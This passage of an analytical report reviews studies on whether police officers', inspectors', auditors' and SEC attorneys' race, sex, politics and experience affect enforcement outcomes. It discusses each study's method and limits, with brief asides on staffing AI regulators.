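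The gaps were larger for offences where officers have more discretion, as the theory of representative bureaucracy predicts. Black officers made 31 per cent fewer stops for "suspicious behaviour" than white officers. Per 100 shifts, they made 0.31 fewer drug arrests, a reduction of about 27 per cent, and 0.23 fewer arrests for violent crime, a reduction of about 11 per cent.

Hispanic officers differed less from white officers. They made 6 per cent fewer stops and used force 12 per cent less often. They treated Hispanic civilians much as white officers did, so a shared identity had no clear effect in their case. Women used force 28 per cent less often than men, and they also used less force within each racial group.

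It is harder to say whether the lower figures mean better policing, because the data do not record what the civilians were doing. White officers may stop Black people without good reason, or Black officers may be more lenient when they see an offence. Ba and colleagues argue, plausibly, that public safety probably suffers little because the reductions mostly involve minor crimes, but they did not measure crime as an outcome. Similarly, an inspector who reports fewer violations may be missing serious problems or ignoring trivial ones.

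The results also apply only to places and times where a comparison was possible. 45 per cent of the cells had officers from more than one racial group, although 97 per cent of officers worked in at least one such cell. The comparison also assumes that officers behave the same whoever their colleagues are, but most stops involve two officers. Ba and colleagues found much the same racial pattern when they counted only the officer listed first, but the comparison would still miss any contagion of the kind Meier describes.

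Researchers have used other kinds of assignment similarly. Hoekstra and Sloan studied police officers whom dispatchers sent to emergency calls. White and Black officers used guns at similar rates in white and racially mixed neighbourhoods, but white officers were five times as likely as Black officers to use them in mostly Black neighbourhoods. West studied traffic accidents, where chance largely determines which officer attends, and found that officers gave more citations to drivers of a different race from their own.

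### Deployment effects and hiring effects

Ba and colleagues call their result a deployment effect, which is the difference in outcome from sending one existing group of staff instead of another to the same situation. A hiring effect is the difference from changing whom an agency recruits. People who argue for diversity in regulators usually have hiring in mind, but the Chicago results do not directly predict a hiring effect.

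A gap from 2012 to 2015 may not last, because policing is changing quickly. Future recruits may also differ from current officers of the same race or sex, particularly if the force has to look beyond the people who already want to join. For example, a force that begins recruiting people who dislike the police will get different Black and white officers from the ones it has now.

Another reason is that hiring more minority officers will change where everyone works. For example, if commanders moved the white officers who are most violent towards Black civilians out of Black neighbourhoods, the remaining white officers there would behave more like their Black colleagues. The measured gap between the two groups would shrink, even though policing had improved. The last reason is that new recruits may change the agency's culture, and with it the conduct of officers who were already there. A hiring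 effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the deployment effect.

Forecasting is also harder because the job can influence its staff. Goncalves and Tuttle measured this influence on party affiliation. They also show in a theoretical model that if police work makes officers less sympathetic to suspects, a department may do better to recruit a different type of person. Hiring people for their views is less useful if the job then changes those views.

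Reassigning existing staff can change outcomes even if no one is hired. Goncalves and Mello (2018), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, studied speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol, whose officers often gave drivers a discount by writing down a lower speed. Minority drivers were less likely to get the discount, and 40 per cent of the officers accounted for all of the discrimination. Moving officers between locations according to how lenient they were could reduce the disparity without changing the overall composition of the patrol.

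### Police officers' politics

Political party is a natural place to look for an effect of staff, because it predicted Americans' attitudes to the police better than race did in a 2016 Pew survey that Ba and colleagues analysed. They also matched staff lists from 99 of the 100 largest local police agencies to voter records, and found that about 32 per cent of the officers were Republicans, compared with 14 per cent of voting-age residents in the areas those officers policed.

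They then used the Chicago method to compare Democratic and Republican officers, across 6.7 million shifts in Chicago from 2012 to 2019 and 1.2 million in Houston from 2017 to 2020. They found no significant overall difference in either city after correcting for the number of tests they had run. The correction is needed because about one test in twenty will look significant by chance even when there is no real difference. Before the correction, Democrats in Chicago made 0.1 fewer drug arrests per 100 shifts than Republicans. The gap in total arrests between Black and white officers over the same period was 1.4 per 100 shifts.

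The only party difference that remained within a racial group was that white Democratic officers in Chicago made slightly more arrests for violent crime than white Republican officers. Most people would not guess this from the parties' positions on policing.

Earlier drafts of this research reported a different result, which other writers still cite. In the 2022 draft, Ba and colleagues reported that Democratic officers in Chicago made fewer stops and arrests and used less force. Wirsching, citing a 2023 draft, puts the reductions at 14, 12 and 24 per cent. The published article does not support these claims. The correction for multiple tests cannot fully explain the change, because even the uncorrected results show only scattered differences between the parties in Chicago, and in both directions.

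The evidence for differences by race was stronger in Chicago than in Houston. Black officers in Chicago still made 28 per cent fewer stops than white officers over the longer period. Black officers in Houston used force less often than white officers, but Ba and colleagues found no detectable difference in their stops or arrests, and Hispanic officers made more stops than white officers. The study may have missed real differences in Houston because the records were poor (someone appears to have deleted every digit 8 from the dates and times in the use-of-force data). The cities also differ in other ways, such as Chicago's rule that officers must live in the city. The large gaps in Chicago are therefore not a safe estimate for another police force, let alone another type of agency.

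Goncalves and Tuttle found party differences in Dallas. Republican officers made more arrests for minor offences and used more force than other officers, but courts convicted a slightly higher share of the people they arrested, and fewer complaints against them were upheld. The pattern was similar among white officers alone. These results conflict with those from Chicago and Houston, but they come from a looser comparison, which matches officers by month and by one of seven large patrol divisions, and adjusts for experience and the number of calls they answered. If Republicans in Dallas tended to work at night or in rougher parts of a division, they would make more arrests for that reason alone.

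The tighter comparison deserves more weight, though it does not prove that party never matters. The party labels come from a commercial database that relies partly on guesses about people's affiliation, and random mistakes in the labels would make Democrats and Republicans look more alike. Daniel Thompson also compared counties where a Democrat or a Republican narrowly won a sheriff's election, and found that sheriffs from both parties complied with federal immigration requests at similar rates.

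### Which designs deserve the most trust

Random assignment is the best design for testing whether existing staff behave differently. A fixed rota like Chicago's comes close, provided that supervisors follow it. Court-imposed hiring quotas come next, because a court's timetable is less likely than an agency's own recruitment plans to follow changes in the agency's work. After that come fixed-effects studies, such as the Dallas analysis, which compare an agency over time, or staff within the same district and month, without a known rule for who gets which case. A correlation across agencies is the weakest design.

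| Design | What it can identify | What it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Random or rule-based assignment | The deployment effect for existing staff | The hiring effect, changes in agency culture, or which trait in the bundle matters |
| Imposed hiring quotas | The effect of a forced change in recruitment on the whole agency | The separate effect of other reforms that came with the court case |
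| Fixed effects | Whether outcomes vary with staff after removing lasting differences between agencies or districts | The effect of staff apart from a new chief, law or workload that arrived at the same time |
| Cross-agency correlation | Whether certain staff and certain outcomes tend to occur together | Whether either one causes the other |

If the question is about hiring, quotas have an advantage over even perfectly random assignment of shifts, because their effects include the new recruits, the reshuffling of existing staff and any change in culture. Harvey and Mattia used employment-discrimination lawsuits against US police forces to study these effects, and found that a larger share of Black officers substantially reduced racial disparities in who became a victim of crime. Other researchers have used similar lawsuits to study the hiring of women. But police forces do not end up in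 court at random. Those that did may have had the most room to improve, so the same quota could achieve less in an agency that already treated people fairly.

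## Do different inspectors notice different harms?

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from factories abroad often hire auditing companies to check working conditions there. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, used the records of one of the world's largest auditing companies to test whether the number of violations recorded in an audit depended on who carried it out. All-female teams recorded slightly more violations than all-male teams in comparable audits, a difference of about 6 per cent.

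### The factory audits

The records cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009, with about 70 per cent of the audits in China. Auditors checked a fixed list of yes-or-no items on subjects such as child labour, working hours, pay, discipline and fire safety, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. Short and colleagues left out subjects that auditors interpreted differently from country to country, such as the right to organise.

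Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so Short and colleagues could compare what different teams recorded at the same factory. They used a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts:

log E(Y) = α_i + βX + γZ

Here E(Y) is the expected number of violations in an audit of factory i. The term α_i is the factory's usual level, which accounts for anything about the factory that stays the same, such as its industry. X describes the team, and Z covers other influences, such as the year, the number of auditors and the factory's number of earlier audits. Raising X by one unit multiplies the expected count by exp(β). For all-female teams β was 0.054, and exp(0.054) is 1.055, which gives the figure of about 6 per cent.

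| Feature of the audit | Change in recorded violations | Change per average audit |
|---|---|---|
| All-female team instead of all-male | +6% | +0.35 |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | +7% | +0.43 |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | +2% | +0.14 |
| A team member who had audited the factory before | −4% | −0.28 |
| Supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | −8% | −0.55 |

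Teams with more experience also recorded more violations. The number rose from about 6.1 when the longest-serving member had two years at the company to about 6.7 at six or seven years, then stopped rising. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no detectable difference.

The gap between all-female and all-male teams was therefore about as large as the effect of two or three training courses, and somewhat smaller than the effect of who paid. The team and payment effects could be equal, though, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 9 per cent for all-female teams and from about 3 to 13 per cent for payment. Both effects remained significant when Short and colleagues looked only at teams of two or more, and when they left out each factory's first audit. The effects of training and of returning auditors shrank in both checks and lost significance.

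The comparison is fair only if the company did not send women to a factory when conditions were at their worst. Managers told Short and colleagues that they assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team, and none mentioned gender. The result also held after excluding the 210 audits for buyers that always got all-female teams. This evidence is reassuring, but it guards against biased assignment less well than randomization or the Chicago police's fixed calendar.

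### Seeing, hearing and recording

Short and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. One is that women may notice more, and they cite psychological research in which women took in most of the available cues while men concentrated on a few obvious ones. This is their least convincing suggestion, because some of that research was about advertisements and facial expressions, which have little in common with a factory floor.

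Workers may also tell female auditors more. Auditors said in interviews that the factories tended to have female workers and male managers, and that the workers talked more openly to female auditors. One said male managers might find it hard to open up to a woman, which could help explain why mixed teams recorded at least as many violations as all-female ones.

Or women may write up more of what they find. In several studies of government offices, women followed the rules more strictly than men. Some sociologists think that people with little standing in an organisation rely on its rules for authority.

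The data can't separate these explanations. The number of recorded violations depends on how many real violations there are, what share of them the team detects, and what share of those it decides to record. If a factory has ten violations, a team that notices seven and records them all reports the same number as a team that notices nine and leaves two out. The 6 per cent gap could come from differences in detection or in recording, or from auditors recording violations that were not real.

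A breakdown by type of violation would help show whether the gap between female and male inspectors arises because workers trust women more. If it does, the gap should be wide for abusive discipline and close to zero for unmarked aisles. Short and colleagues analysed only the total number of violations, and they had no data on the sex of each factory's workers.

Even the stricter teams may have missed a great deal. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. In the main dataset, 78 per cent of audits were announced, which gave managers several weeks to prepare.

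### Inspectors who come back

Whether an inspector has visited a site before may matter more than the inspector's background. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) examined 426,831 hygiene inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants between 2004 and 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant recorded an average of 9.36 violations, 27 per cent more than the 7.38 recorded by inspectors who had been there before. The count rose when a new inspector arrived and fell on that inspector's second visit.

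Jin and Lee found little sign that the state was sending new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants. Many changes of inspector came from retirements and new hires, and the gap remained when Jin and Lee looked only at those changes. They also doubt that restaurants gradually corrupted their inspectors. Only 1.6 per cent of regular inspections led to a fine, a separate office set the amount, and a restaurant willing to pay a bribe had good reason to offer it on the first visit.

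Jin and Lee consider two other explanations. Restaurants may learn what their inspector cares about. If the usual inspector is strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperature, the restaurant will scrub the bathroom, and a new inspector with a thermometer will find plenty to record. Alternatively, inspectors may look everywhere on a first visit and later concentrate on the spots where they found problems before. To separate the two, Jin and Lee included these terms in a model of the logarithm of expected violations:

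β_new · NEW + β_hetero · (μ_i − μ_prev)

NEW equals one on an inspector's first visit to a restaurant and zero otherwise. μ_i and μ_prev measure how strict the current and previous inspectors are across all the restaurants they visit. If restaurants prepare for the inspector they expect, a new inspector who is stricter than the last one should find extra violations, so β_hetero should be positive. β_new is the effect of a first visit regardless of who the previous inspector was.

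After this adjustment, a new inspector recorded 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector would have recorded on a second visit, and the gap was largest for the most serious category. Preparation for a particular inspector had little effect. A new inspector who was 65 per cent stricter than the last found only 1.9 per cent more critical violations because of such preparation, and the effect in the other two categories was zero or negative. Jin and Lee attribute the first-visit effect to closer attention, which is the most plausible explanation, although they did not directly measure where inspectors looked.

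The 4 per cent effect of returning auditors in the factory study is much smaller and less reliable. One reason may be that Short and colleagues counted a team as returning if any member had visited the factory before, so a returning team could include newcomers.

One remedy is to rotate inspectors. In Jin and Lee's simulations, assigning inspectors at random within each district raised the share of first visits from 27 per cent to over 80 per cent, and recorded violations by 11 to 18 per cent. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one produced an increase in recorded violations 12 to 17 times as large, but the strictest inspector may be recording things that do not matter. Rotation also adds travel costs, and an AI regulator would have almost nobody to rotate if only two of its staff understood a technical subject.

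### Differences between individual inspectors

Inspectors doing the same job can differ by far more than 6 per cent. Jin and Lee estimated how many violations each inspector added or subtracted after accounting for differences between restaurants. Apart from a few outliers, the estimates ranged from −6 to +16, compared with an average count of 7.9 violations. Inspectors also differed in which of the 55 items on the form they cited most. But many of the estimates are imprecise. In the main model, only 22 of the 358 inspectors differed significantly from the benchmark inspector on critical violations. On non-critical violations, which are more common and so easier to compare, 166 did.

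RAND, a US research organisation, found a similar spread among workplace safety inspectors in California. It compared 144 inspectors who had each handled at least 20 safety complaints. Leaving aside the top and bottom tenths, the share of inspections in which an inspector cited no violations ranged from 17 to 61 per cent, and the average number of violations ranged from 1.05 to 4.81. These ranges barely changed among inspectors with at least 60 such inspections, so small samples do not explain the spread. But RAND cautions that some of the variation surely reflects the conditions inspectors found rather than the choices they made.

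These differences had little visible effect on safety. The inspector's identity explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in how injury rates changed after an inspection. Depending on the model, 17 or 21 of 140 inspectors had results significantly different from those of the reference inspector, compared with about seven expected by chance. None of the practices RAND examined, including how often an inspector issued no citations, predicted a fall in injuries.

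Insurers and claims administrators failed to submit about a quarter of the required injury reports, and RAND had to drop over half of the firms because it could not match them to employment records. Data this poor hide real differences, so the 3 per cent figure may be too low. Still, inspectors who record twice as many violations may not prevent twice as much harm.

The findings on experience are similar. In Florida, inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections recorded 18 to 27 per cent more violations. Earlier research on government agencies suggests that new inspectors cite everything because they lack the confidence to judge which violations are dangerous. In California, however, injuries fell more after visits by experienced inspectors. Unlike the Florida inspectors, the factory auditors recorded more violations the more experience they had.

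RAND also cites Gray and Mendeloff's finding that health inspections prevented more injuries than safety inspections did. Industrial hygienists, who have more professional training than safety inspectors, carry out the health inspections. Their training may explain the result, but so may the longer time they spend at each site.

### Adding another inspector

Adding a second inspector may change an inspection even if both inspectors have identical backgrounds. This is hard to test because an agency may send larger teams to sites where it expects trouble. *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) addresses this problem by using changes in team size caused by weather. US government inspectors travel by helicopter to oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. When high winds close part of a district, the inspectors who were due to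 go there join colleagues flying to calmer areas. Uneven winds therefore make some teams larger for reasons unrelated to the platforms they visit.

The researchers examined 2,008 inspections from 2003 to 2010 in the district where platforms were most spread out. They measured how uneven the wind was by the standard deviation of wind speed across the district. A rise of one metre per second in that figure added about 0.062 inspectors to the average team and about 0.016 facility shut-ins per inspection. A facility shut-in is an order to stop all production on a platform, which can cost a large platform over $900,000 a day. Dividing 0.016 by 0.062 gives about 0.25 extra shut-ins per inspection for each extra inspector.

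The usual rate was only 0.034 per inspection, so this effect is very large, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.48. The ordinary regression, which doesn't use the wind, gives an increase of 0.034, which would still double the usual rate.

Part of the increase could come from inspectors finding more violations, because one can test safety equipment while another reads the paperwork. Two people are also harder to talk out of a sanction than one. A government investigation found that platform staff made remarks such as "there goes my bonus" to discourage inspectors from issuing violations. The wind-based estimates showed no significant increase in warnings or in orders to stop single pieces of equipment, but they were too imprecise to rule one out. The researchers also found no significant effect on later accidents, which were so rare that only a large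 change would have been detectable.

### Women police officers and reports of violence

The police learn of many violent crimes only if the victim tells them. Miller and Segal (2019), in *Do Female Officers Improve Law Enforcement Quality?*, studied the late 1970s to the early 1990s, when women's share of officers in large US police forces rose from 3.4 to 10.1 per cent. As the share rose in an area, women reported more of the violent crimes committed against them, especially domestic violence. There was no such change for violent crimes against men, or when forces hired more women as civilian staff.

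Miller and Segal's evidence is much better than the association Meier cites between female officers and reports of sexual assault. Police records alone can't show whether victims have become more willing to report, because a rise in reports could also mean a rise in crime. Miller and Segal used survey data on crimes people had experienced, including those they never reported, so they could calculate the share reported to the police.

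A city that hires more women may also make other reforms that affect the results. To account for this, the study first used a fixed-effects comparison of areas over time, with controls for local economic and policy changes. It then repeated the analysis using only the increases in female officers that came from affirmative-action plans, which outsiders imposed on police forces after employment-discrimination cases. These forces had been resisting the recruitment of women, so their own enthusiasm for reform is unlikely to explain the results.

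The two approaches gave similar results, and the effect was often larger in the forces that had to hire more women. The court cases may also have led to other changes, but it is hard to see why a dispute about police jobs would make victims report more violence against women, and not against men, unless the new officers played a part.

More reporting seems to have led to more protection. Killings by intimate partners and repeated domestic abuse both became less common. Homicide is a useful check because the police count does not depend on a victim's willingness to come forward.

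It is less clear how female officers produced these changes. Miller told the University of Virginia that the officers may have led whole departments to take domestic violence more seriously, at a time when many saw it as a private matter, or that victims may have felt more comfortable reporting to a woman, which would be symbolic representation.

Female officers may also notice more once they arrive. Chen examined physical-abuse incidents in two US cities and found that female officers discovered domestic violence in more of them than male officers did. Most of the difference came from officers who had at least ten years' experience or worked the day shift. Ponce de Leon describes earlier research on individual officers and crimes against women as sparse and correlational, so there is little to compare this finding with.

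McCrary's *The Effect of Court-Ordered Hiring Quotas on the Composition and Quality* examines racial quotas in US city police forces. The quotas raised the Black share of new officers by about 14 percentage points but did not appear to affect city crime rates. This need not conflict with Miller and Segal's results, because McCrary's study concerns race and because official crime rates depend on both how much crime occurs and how much of it victims report. If crime fell while reporting rose, the two changes could cancel out.

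### What inventors choose to work on

Factory auditors and restaurant inspectors work from a list that somebody else wrote. Inventors have more room to follow their interests because they choose their own subjects. In *Who do we invent for?* (2021), Koning, Samila and Ferguson studied US biomedical patents filed from 1976 through 2010. Koning explained in The Conversation that they ran the title, abstract and opening summary of 441,504 patents through software that identifies whether a text focuses on women or men.

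Koning and colleagues found that all-female teams of inventors were 35 per cent more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. If, hypothetically, 10 per cent of the men's patents had that focus, 13.5 per cent of the women's would. The gap persisted over decades and across areas of research, so women's choice of fields such as obstetrics does not fully explain it.

According to McGill University's *Patently harmful*, female inventors were also more likely to test whether their inventions affected men and women differently, for example by causing worse side effects in women. This is the closest the patent research comes to showing who detects harms, since a researcher who never separates results by sex will not notice a side effect that occurs mainly in women.

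Inventors are a poor guide to routine inspection because they can spend years on a subject that interests them, while a regulator has a legal remit, a queue of complaints and a supervisor. The patents are more informative about how staff set priorities when they have similar freedom, as in a testing institute whose researchers decide which dangers to investigate. Even then, a public body can direct its staff towards a neglected subject, which nobody could do for inventors as a group.

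Selection is also a problem, because women were co-inventors on only a quarter of the patents, and those who managed to become inventors may have cared unusually strongly about women's health. Koning and colleagues calculate that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions focused on women. Their estimate assumes that the additional women would have chosen the same subjects as the women who did file patents.

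### Which harms depend on the observer

An inspector's identity should matter most when the main evidence is what workers are willing to say. Harassment, threats and forced overtime may leave nothing for an inspector to see, especially if managers have falsified the timesheets. If workers don't trust the inspector enough to describe these abuses, the report will omit them. Miller and Segal's results fit this, because reporting rose for female victims but not for male ones.

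Local knowledge should also matter when there is too much to check and an inspector has to know where to look. A study by Huber, which RAND describes, found that planned federal workplace inspections recorded 28 per cent more violations when a worker accompanied the inspector. It found no such effect in inspections that followed a complaint, where the inspector already knew what to look for. Huber concluded that the workers made a difference by providing information, not by putting pressure on the inspector. An oversight body may therefore get some of the benefit of local knowledge by talking to the right people, without hiring them. Testers of AI systems also have far more to check than they can cover, since a chatbot can fail in any language and on any subject.

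An inspector's background should matter much less when an instrument takes the measurement. Two inspectors who put the same thermometer in the same fridge will read the same temperature, whatever their sex, politics or previous job. The same goes for checking whether an AI company filed an incident report before the deadline.

None of these studies tests the distinction directly. Jin and Lee found that the first-visit gap varied from 3.8 to 16.7 per cent across four common items on the restaurant form, so some violations depend more on the inspector than others, but they did not examine whether those violations required more judgement. Even with an instrument, the inspector chooses which fridge to test, unless the agency has fixed rules about where and when to take readings.

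## Do regulators' demographics and politics change how hard they enforce?

The most relevant study of race and enforcement is about the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the most detailed one on politics is about the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets and whose lawyers are mostly Democrats.

### Race at the Environmental Protection Agency

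Liang, Park and Zhao (2020), in *Representative Bureaucracy, Distributional Equity, and Environmental Justice*, tested whether the EPA enforces more in minority neighbourhoods when more of its staff come from minorities. They used nationwide data on census block groups, which usually hold 600 to 3,000 people. In an early version of the analysis, they counted the formal and informal enforcement actions that the EPA led in each block group, and measured representation as the minority share of EPA staff in the county. The model also included the race and party of the local member of Congress, who might press the agency to act regardless of who worked there.

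A more racially representative workforce was associated with more enforcement in communities that had unusually large minority populations and severe environmental problems. The association was stronger in neighbourhoods with more race-related social vulnerability.

Liang and colleagues found an effect where race is salient, which is mainly where representative bureaucracy predicts one. This pattern is more informative than a simple link between minority staff and enforcement would be. If offices with more minority staff were just stricter or had bigger budgets, enforcement should be higher in white suburbs too.

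This is still a correlation, and no court order or fixed rota determined who worked where. The EPA bases much of its staff in Washington and ten regional offices, so an office's racial mix partly reflects the city around it. The Atlanta office can recruit from a far larger Black population than the Denver office. The region around Atlanta may also have more polluters close to Black neighbourhoods and more campaigners who complain about them, which would raise enforcement there regardless of who worked in the office. Alternatively, a manager who cares about environmental justice (reducing the extra pollution that poor and minority communities live with) might both recruit more minority staff and send more inspectors to those communities.

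Some testimony suggests that staff attitudes affect this work. President Clinton ordered federal agencies to consider environmental justice in 1994. According to E&E News' *EPA's biggest civil rights obstacle?*, former staff and a new book describe intense resistance to the order from the EPA's rank and file over the following decades. These accounts fit the idea that different staff would have enforced differently, but they do not show that the resistance depended on the staff's race.

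The EPA has also changed since the study. E&E News' *Sitting duck* describes how quickly it carried out President Trump's order to end diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives, which its head, Lee Zeldin, called "forced discrimination programs". Officials probably now have much less discretion to prioritise polluted minority neighbourhoods, so the association that Liang and colleagues found may no longer hold.

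### Who becomes a lawyer at the SEC

No more than three of the SEC's five commissioners may belong to the same party, but no such limit applies to the staff, who open investigations, negotiate settlements and recommend penalties. In *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators*, Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura (2026) matched about 4,500 attorneys in the SEC's payroll records from 1996 to 2023 with public records. They worked out each attorney's party from voter registrations and participation in primaries, and used political donations when the voting records were unclear. Donations seem to be a good guide to party, since Virginia attorneys whose donations marked them as Democrats or Republicans cast about 80 per cent of their primary votes in that party's primary.

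Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about four to one. They were the majority in all 12 offices, including Salt Lake City and Fort Worth. Under every president from Clinton to Biden, they made up at least 70 per cent of recruits whose party was known.

Lawyers lean Democratic, which explains part of the imbalance. Among people registered as Democrats or Republicans, Democrats made up about 80 per cent of SEC attorneys, 71 per cent of attorneys at other securities regulators, 63 per cent of attorneys in the private sector and roughly half of all voters.

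To see how the rest arose, Chen and colleagues compared SEC attorneys with lawyers who had spent their whole careers in the private sector. Democrats were 34 per cent more likely to have joined the SEC than Republicans from the same law school class and home state. The gap was 0.8 percentage points, because only about 2.3 per cent of the lawyers in this comparison ever worked there.

Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that Democrats are more drawn to public service. Among lawyers who did enter government or nonprofit work, Democrats and Republicans from the same law school class were about equally likely to choose the SEC, so the imbalance seems to have little to do with financial regulation specifically. However, the records show only who joined, not who applied, so the SEC's hiring decisions may also have contributed.

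Democrats also stayed longer. In any given year they were 21 to 27 per cent less likely to leave than Republicans, which corresponds to annual departure rates of about 6.3 per cent for Democrats and 7.9 per cent for Republicans. At those rates, about 52 per cent of Democrats and 44 per cent of Republicans would remain after ten years. Probably as a result, Democrats were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to reach management.

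The job doesn't seem to change attorneys' politics, whereas Goncalves and Tuttle found that police work did change officers' politics. Attorneys changed party only 93 times in 28 years of records, and moves from Democrat to Republican (33) were about as common as the reverse (31).

### The 2001–2002 pay rise

Pay is the other part of the explanation. A large law firm would have paid the typical SEC attorney about $164,000 more a year. If Republicans care more about money, as some surveys and experiments suggest, they should be quicker to leave when the gap is wide.

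Chen and colleagues tested this at the SEC, which raised its attorneys' pay by a total of 36 per cent in 2001 and 2002 to try to keep them. The study followed people who worked there before 2001, so new recruits attracted by the higher pay can't explain the results. Before the rise, Republicans were 5.7 percentage points more likely than Democrats to leave in a given year. Afterwards, the gap was 1.6 points.

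The estimate of the shrinkage is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly zero to 8 points. George W. Bush became president in January 2001, just as the "after" period began, so Republicans may instead have stayed because they preferred to work under a Republican administration. Comparing the two parties within the same year removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a weak job market, but it does not rule out this explanation.

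Evidence from other years makes the pay explanation more believable. From 2000 onwards, Republicans were more likely to leave when law firms' pay rose further above the SEC's. Democrats' departures hardly changed in two of the three versions of the analysis, but rose in the strictest one. Republicans and Democrats had similar academic records, so ability is unlikely to explain the difference. A regulator's pay scale can apparently shift its political makeup even if it doesn't ask job applicants about their politics.

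### Penalties when attorney and defendant differ politically

SEC attorneys have a good deal of discretion. The law sets maximum penalties but gives no formula for setting the actual amount. Attorneys decide how many violations to count, how much of a defendant's profit was illegal and how much credit to give for cooperation. They can also recommend a ban (a "bar") for anyone they judge unfit to work in the industry or run a public company. The commissioners vote on these recommendations, but 89 per cent of defendants settle, and the attorneys negotiate the terms.

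Chen and colleagues collected 486 enforcement cases from 2002 to 2023, involving 593 companies and individuals. For a company, they used the party of its chief executive. They identified the most senior attorney on each case as the supervisor and estimated

Outcome = β × Misaligned + controls + fixed effects + error

The variable Misaligned equals one if the supervisor is a Democrat and the defendant a Republican, or the reverse, and zero otherwise. The controls include the laws the defendant allegedly broke, whether the case involved fraud and whether the Department of Justice took part. The strictest version adds a fixed effect for each supervisor, so it compares defendants whom the same person handled, and a supervisor who is harsh with everyone can't produce the result.

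| Outcome | Average | Change when supervisor and defendant belong to opposing parties | Same, comparing one supervisor's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC drops the case | 4% | −4 points | −3 points (weak evidence) |
| Any monetary sanction | 65% | +6 to +7 points | +6 points (not significant) |
| Bar from industry or office | about 50% | +9 to +14 points | +11 points (significant) |
| Size of monetary sanction | $26 million | +42% to +80% | +42% (weak evidence) |

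"Weak evidence" here means significant only at the 10 per cent level.

The result on bars is the most convincing, and it concerns the decision that depends most on an attorney's opinion of the defendant. The other results are weaker. Only about 29 of the 701 outcomes in the data were dismissals, so a few unusual cases could have produced much of that gap. The 42 per cent increase in sanctions, which Chen and colleagues put at $10.7 million for the average case, has a confidence interval from about −4 to +110 per cent. The estimate also fell from 80 per cent as they added controls, so a good part of the original gap reflected differences between the cases.

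It is also hard to call this an effect of misalignment in general, because most misaligned pairs probably had a Democratic supervisor and a Republican defendant. Among supervisors, 76 per cent were Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, while 58 per cent of defendants were Republicans and 29 per cent Democrats. If the SEC paired them at random, a Democratic supervisor would face a Republican defendant in 0.76 × 0.58 = 44 per cent of pairs, and a Republican supervisor would face a Democratic defendant in 0.10 × 0.29 = 3 per cent. The first combination would make up about 15 in every 16 misaligned pairs.

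This makes it hard to tell whether attorneys are harder on people from the other party or whether Republican defendants get harsher outcomes from everybody, perhaps because they contest the SEC's demands more or had committed worse offences. A fixed effect for each supervisor doesn't separate the two explanations, because most supervisors are Democrats, and their misaligned cases are the ones with Republican defendants. The best test would be whether Republican supervisors are harder on Democratic defendants, but there are few Republican supervisors, and the list of controls does not include the defendant's own party.

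### How the SEC assigns cases

Supervisors' politics would also appear to cause harsher penalties if the SEC gave the worst Republican offenders to Democratic supervisors. Chen and colleagues found that offices with more Democrats were no more likely to receive cases against Republicans. Within an office, attorneys from the opposing party were no more likely to become the supervisor on a case. An average candidate had about a 7 per cent chance of selection, and belonging to the opposing party changed it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Pay, caseload and experience with the type of offence affected selection much more.

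They also ran 1,000 simulations that assigned supervisors using only these practical factors. The share of misaligned cases in the real data was almost the same as the average in the simulations.

This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than the fixed rota in the Chicago police study, because SEC managers choose the supervisor after learning something about the case. The simulations show that managers did not pair opposing parties unusually often, but they could still have given Democratic supervisors the more serious of the Republican cases.

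### Whether the misaligned cases were worse

The two groups of cases looked similar by category. Fraud featured in 18 per cent of the misaligned cases and 16 per cent of the others, and 55 per cent of each group involved alleged intent or recklessness. Because these categories are crude, Chen and colleagues also checked share prices. Investors have a financial reason to judge how bad alleged misconduct is when news of it first comes out, before the SEC has assigned a team. Share prices fell by about 10 per cent in both groups over the following days. When they added the size of this fall to their controls, the differences in sanctions and bars remained.

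The check covers only 151 observations, though, and its margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so investors could have thought the misaligned cases considerably worse without the test detecting it. Share prices also reflect the damage to the whole company, which makes them a poor measure of one executive's part in the misconduct or the strength of the evidence against that person, which are what matter for a bar.

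Share prices also provide some evidence on the outcome. In the days after a court approved the settlement, companies in misaligned cases lost 2.7 per cent more of their value than the others, which Chen and colleagues equate to $98 million for the average firm. But there was no difference in the first three days, when most of the fall should have come if investors were reacting to an unexpectedly harsh penalty.

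Finally, Chen and colleagues used a standard calculation, the Oster test, and found that an unmeasured factor could explain away the results only if it were at least 2.9 times as strongly related to misalignment as all the measured factors together. This is helpful if the measured factors include most of what matters, but the study doesn't directly measure the strength of the evidence or how far the defendant cooperates, two of the most important influences on a settlement.

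The data also omit investigations that attorneys closed without charges, just as Florida's records omit drivers whom officers chose not to stop. If Democratic supervisors drop the weaker cases against fellow Democrats, the study will understate the political gap.

### The share of variation that supervisors explain

Chen and colleagues also measured how much sanctions varied between supervisors, whatever their politics. The identity of the supervisor, the senior attorney on a case, explained 18 per cent of the variation in whether a defendant had to pay anything and 28 per cent of the variation in the amount. The SEC's politically appointed chair and the regional office together explained only 6 to 9 per cent.

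The supervisors' share is probably too high. Chen and colleagues added groups of variables to the model one at a time and credited each group with the improvement in fit. When two groups overlap, the group added first gets the credit for whatever both could explain. Supervisors were added before the characteristics of the case, which then explained another 27 to 30 per cent. If some supervisors specialise in large frauds, the larger penalties for those frauds count towards the supervisors' share.

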